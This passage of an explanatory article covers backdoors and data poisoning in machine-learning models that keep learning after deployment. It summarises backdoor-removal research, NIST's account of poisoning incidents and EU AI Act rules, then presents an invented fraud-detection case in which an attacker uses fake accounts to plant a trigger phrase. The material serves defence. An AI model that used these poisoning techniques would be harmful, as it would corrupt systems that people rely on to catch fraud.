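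Others try to repair the weights. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), the operator trains the poisoned model further on examples with the trigger, measures how the weights move, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) first identifies the class the attacker was targeting, then estimates how a trigger changes the signals inside the model, and finally trains the model to resist that change. Without the first step, the backdoor still disappeared in most cases, but in two it kept working 17% and 20% of the time. For now, an operator with saved versions and good records should probably retrain from a clean version, and use unlearning only when retraining would take too long.

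### What official guidance says about models that learn in use

In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST blames continual updating for three real incidents. One involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which NIST says learned from users in real time, though Microsoft's apology didn't establish that. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter. In the third, people submitted slightly altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, causing it to misclassify that family. NIST doesn't suggest that any of these attackers had stolen weights.

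NIST (2026) gives more practical advice in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI. Its two example systems, one that predicts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants, both learn from results. NIST tells operators to include changing models in their records of how a system is set up, to look for vulnerabilities after significant changes to a model, and not to deploy a model that falls short of their quality standards. It also warns that small configuration changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour. It doesn't specify how often to test a model that changes every night, or how far it may drift. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only this outline when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026.

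The EU AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore overstates the case when it says that the Act, like the UK's approach, assumes a clear line between developing a model and deploying it. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, and to protect against data poisoning. Article 43 exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider planned and documented them in advance. The operator would still have to notice when a poisoned update went beyond the planned changes. NIST says that the UK's AI Security Institute is working with it to maintain the taxonomy.

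### An invented incident

Heron is an imaginary service that checks invoices for fraud. Every night it learns from the corrections its customers' accountants made that day. On 1 June, the operator discovers that an intruder copied its weights on 4 May.

The operator stops the nightly training but keeps recording corrections. The general tests show nothing wrong, since the current version catches 96.3% of fraudulent invoices and the version from 27 April catches 96.1%. The operator then runs both versions on the two million invoices that arrived in May. The versions give different results for 9,000 invoices, 240 of which contain the same odd phrase in the payment terms. The April version flags all 240 as suspicious, but the current version approves them. Staff telephone the supposed suppliers and find that most don't exist.

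The operator goes back to the April version, which is older than the stolen one, and has staff check any invoice that contains the phrase. The records show that 22 accounts marked 310 such invoices as genuine, and 20 of those accounts opened after the theft. Heron accepts at most 15 corrections per account for any one kind of invoice, so the attacker needed at least 21 accounts for that many.

The operator removes everything those 22 accounts sent and retrains from the April version. The new model still approves 30 of the 240 invoices, so some of the poison must have come from elsewhere. The operator can't find the rest, so they discard all 6,000 corrections about new suppliers since 4 May, most of them honest, and retrain again. The model now flags all 240 invoices, but it also raises more false alarms about genuine new suppliers, and will until it relearns what the honest corrections had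 taught it.

The thief still has the architecture and a set of weights close to the new ones. The operator writes new hidden tests and starts training a replacement from a different base model. Until the replacement is ready, Heron learns once a week instead of every night, which gives staff time to review the disagreements before each release.
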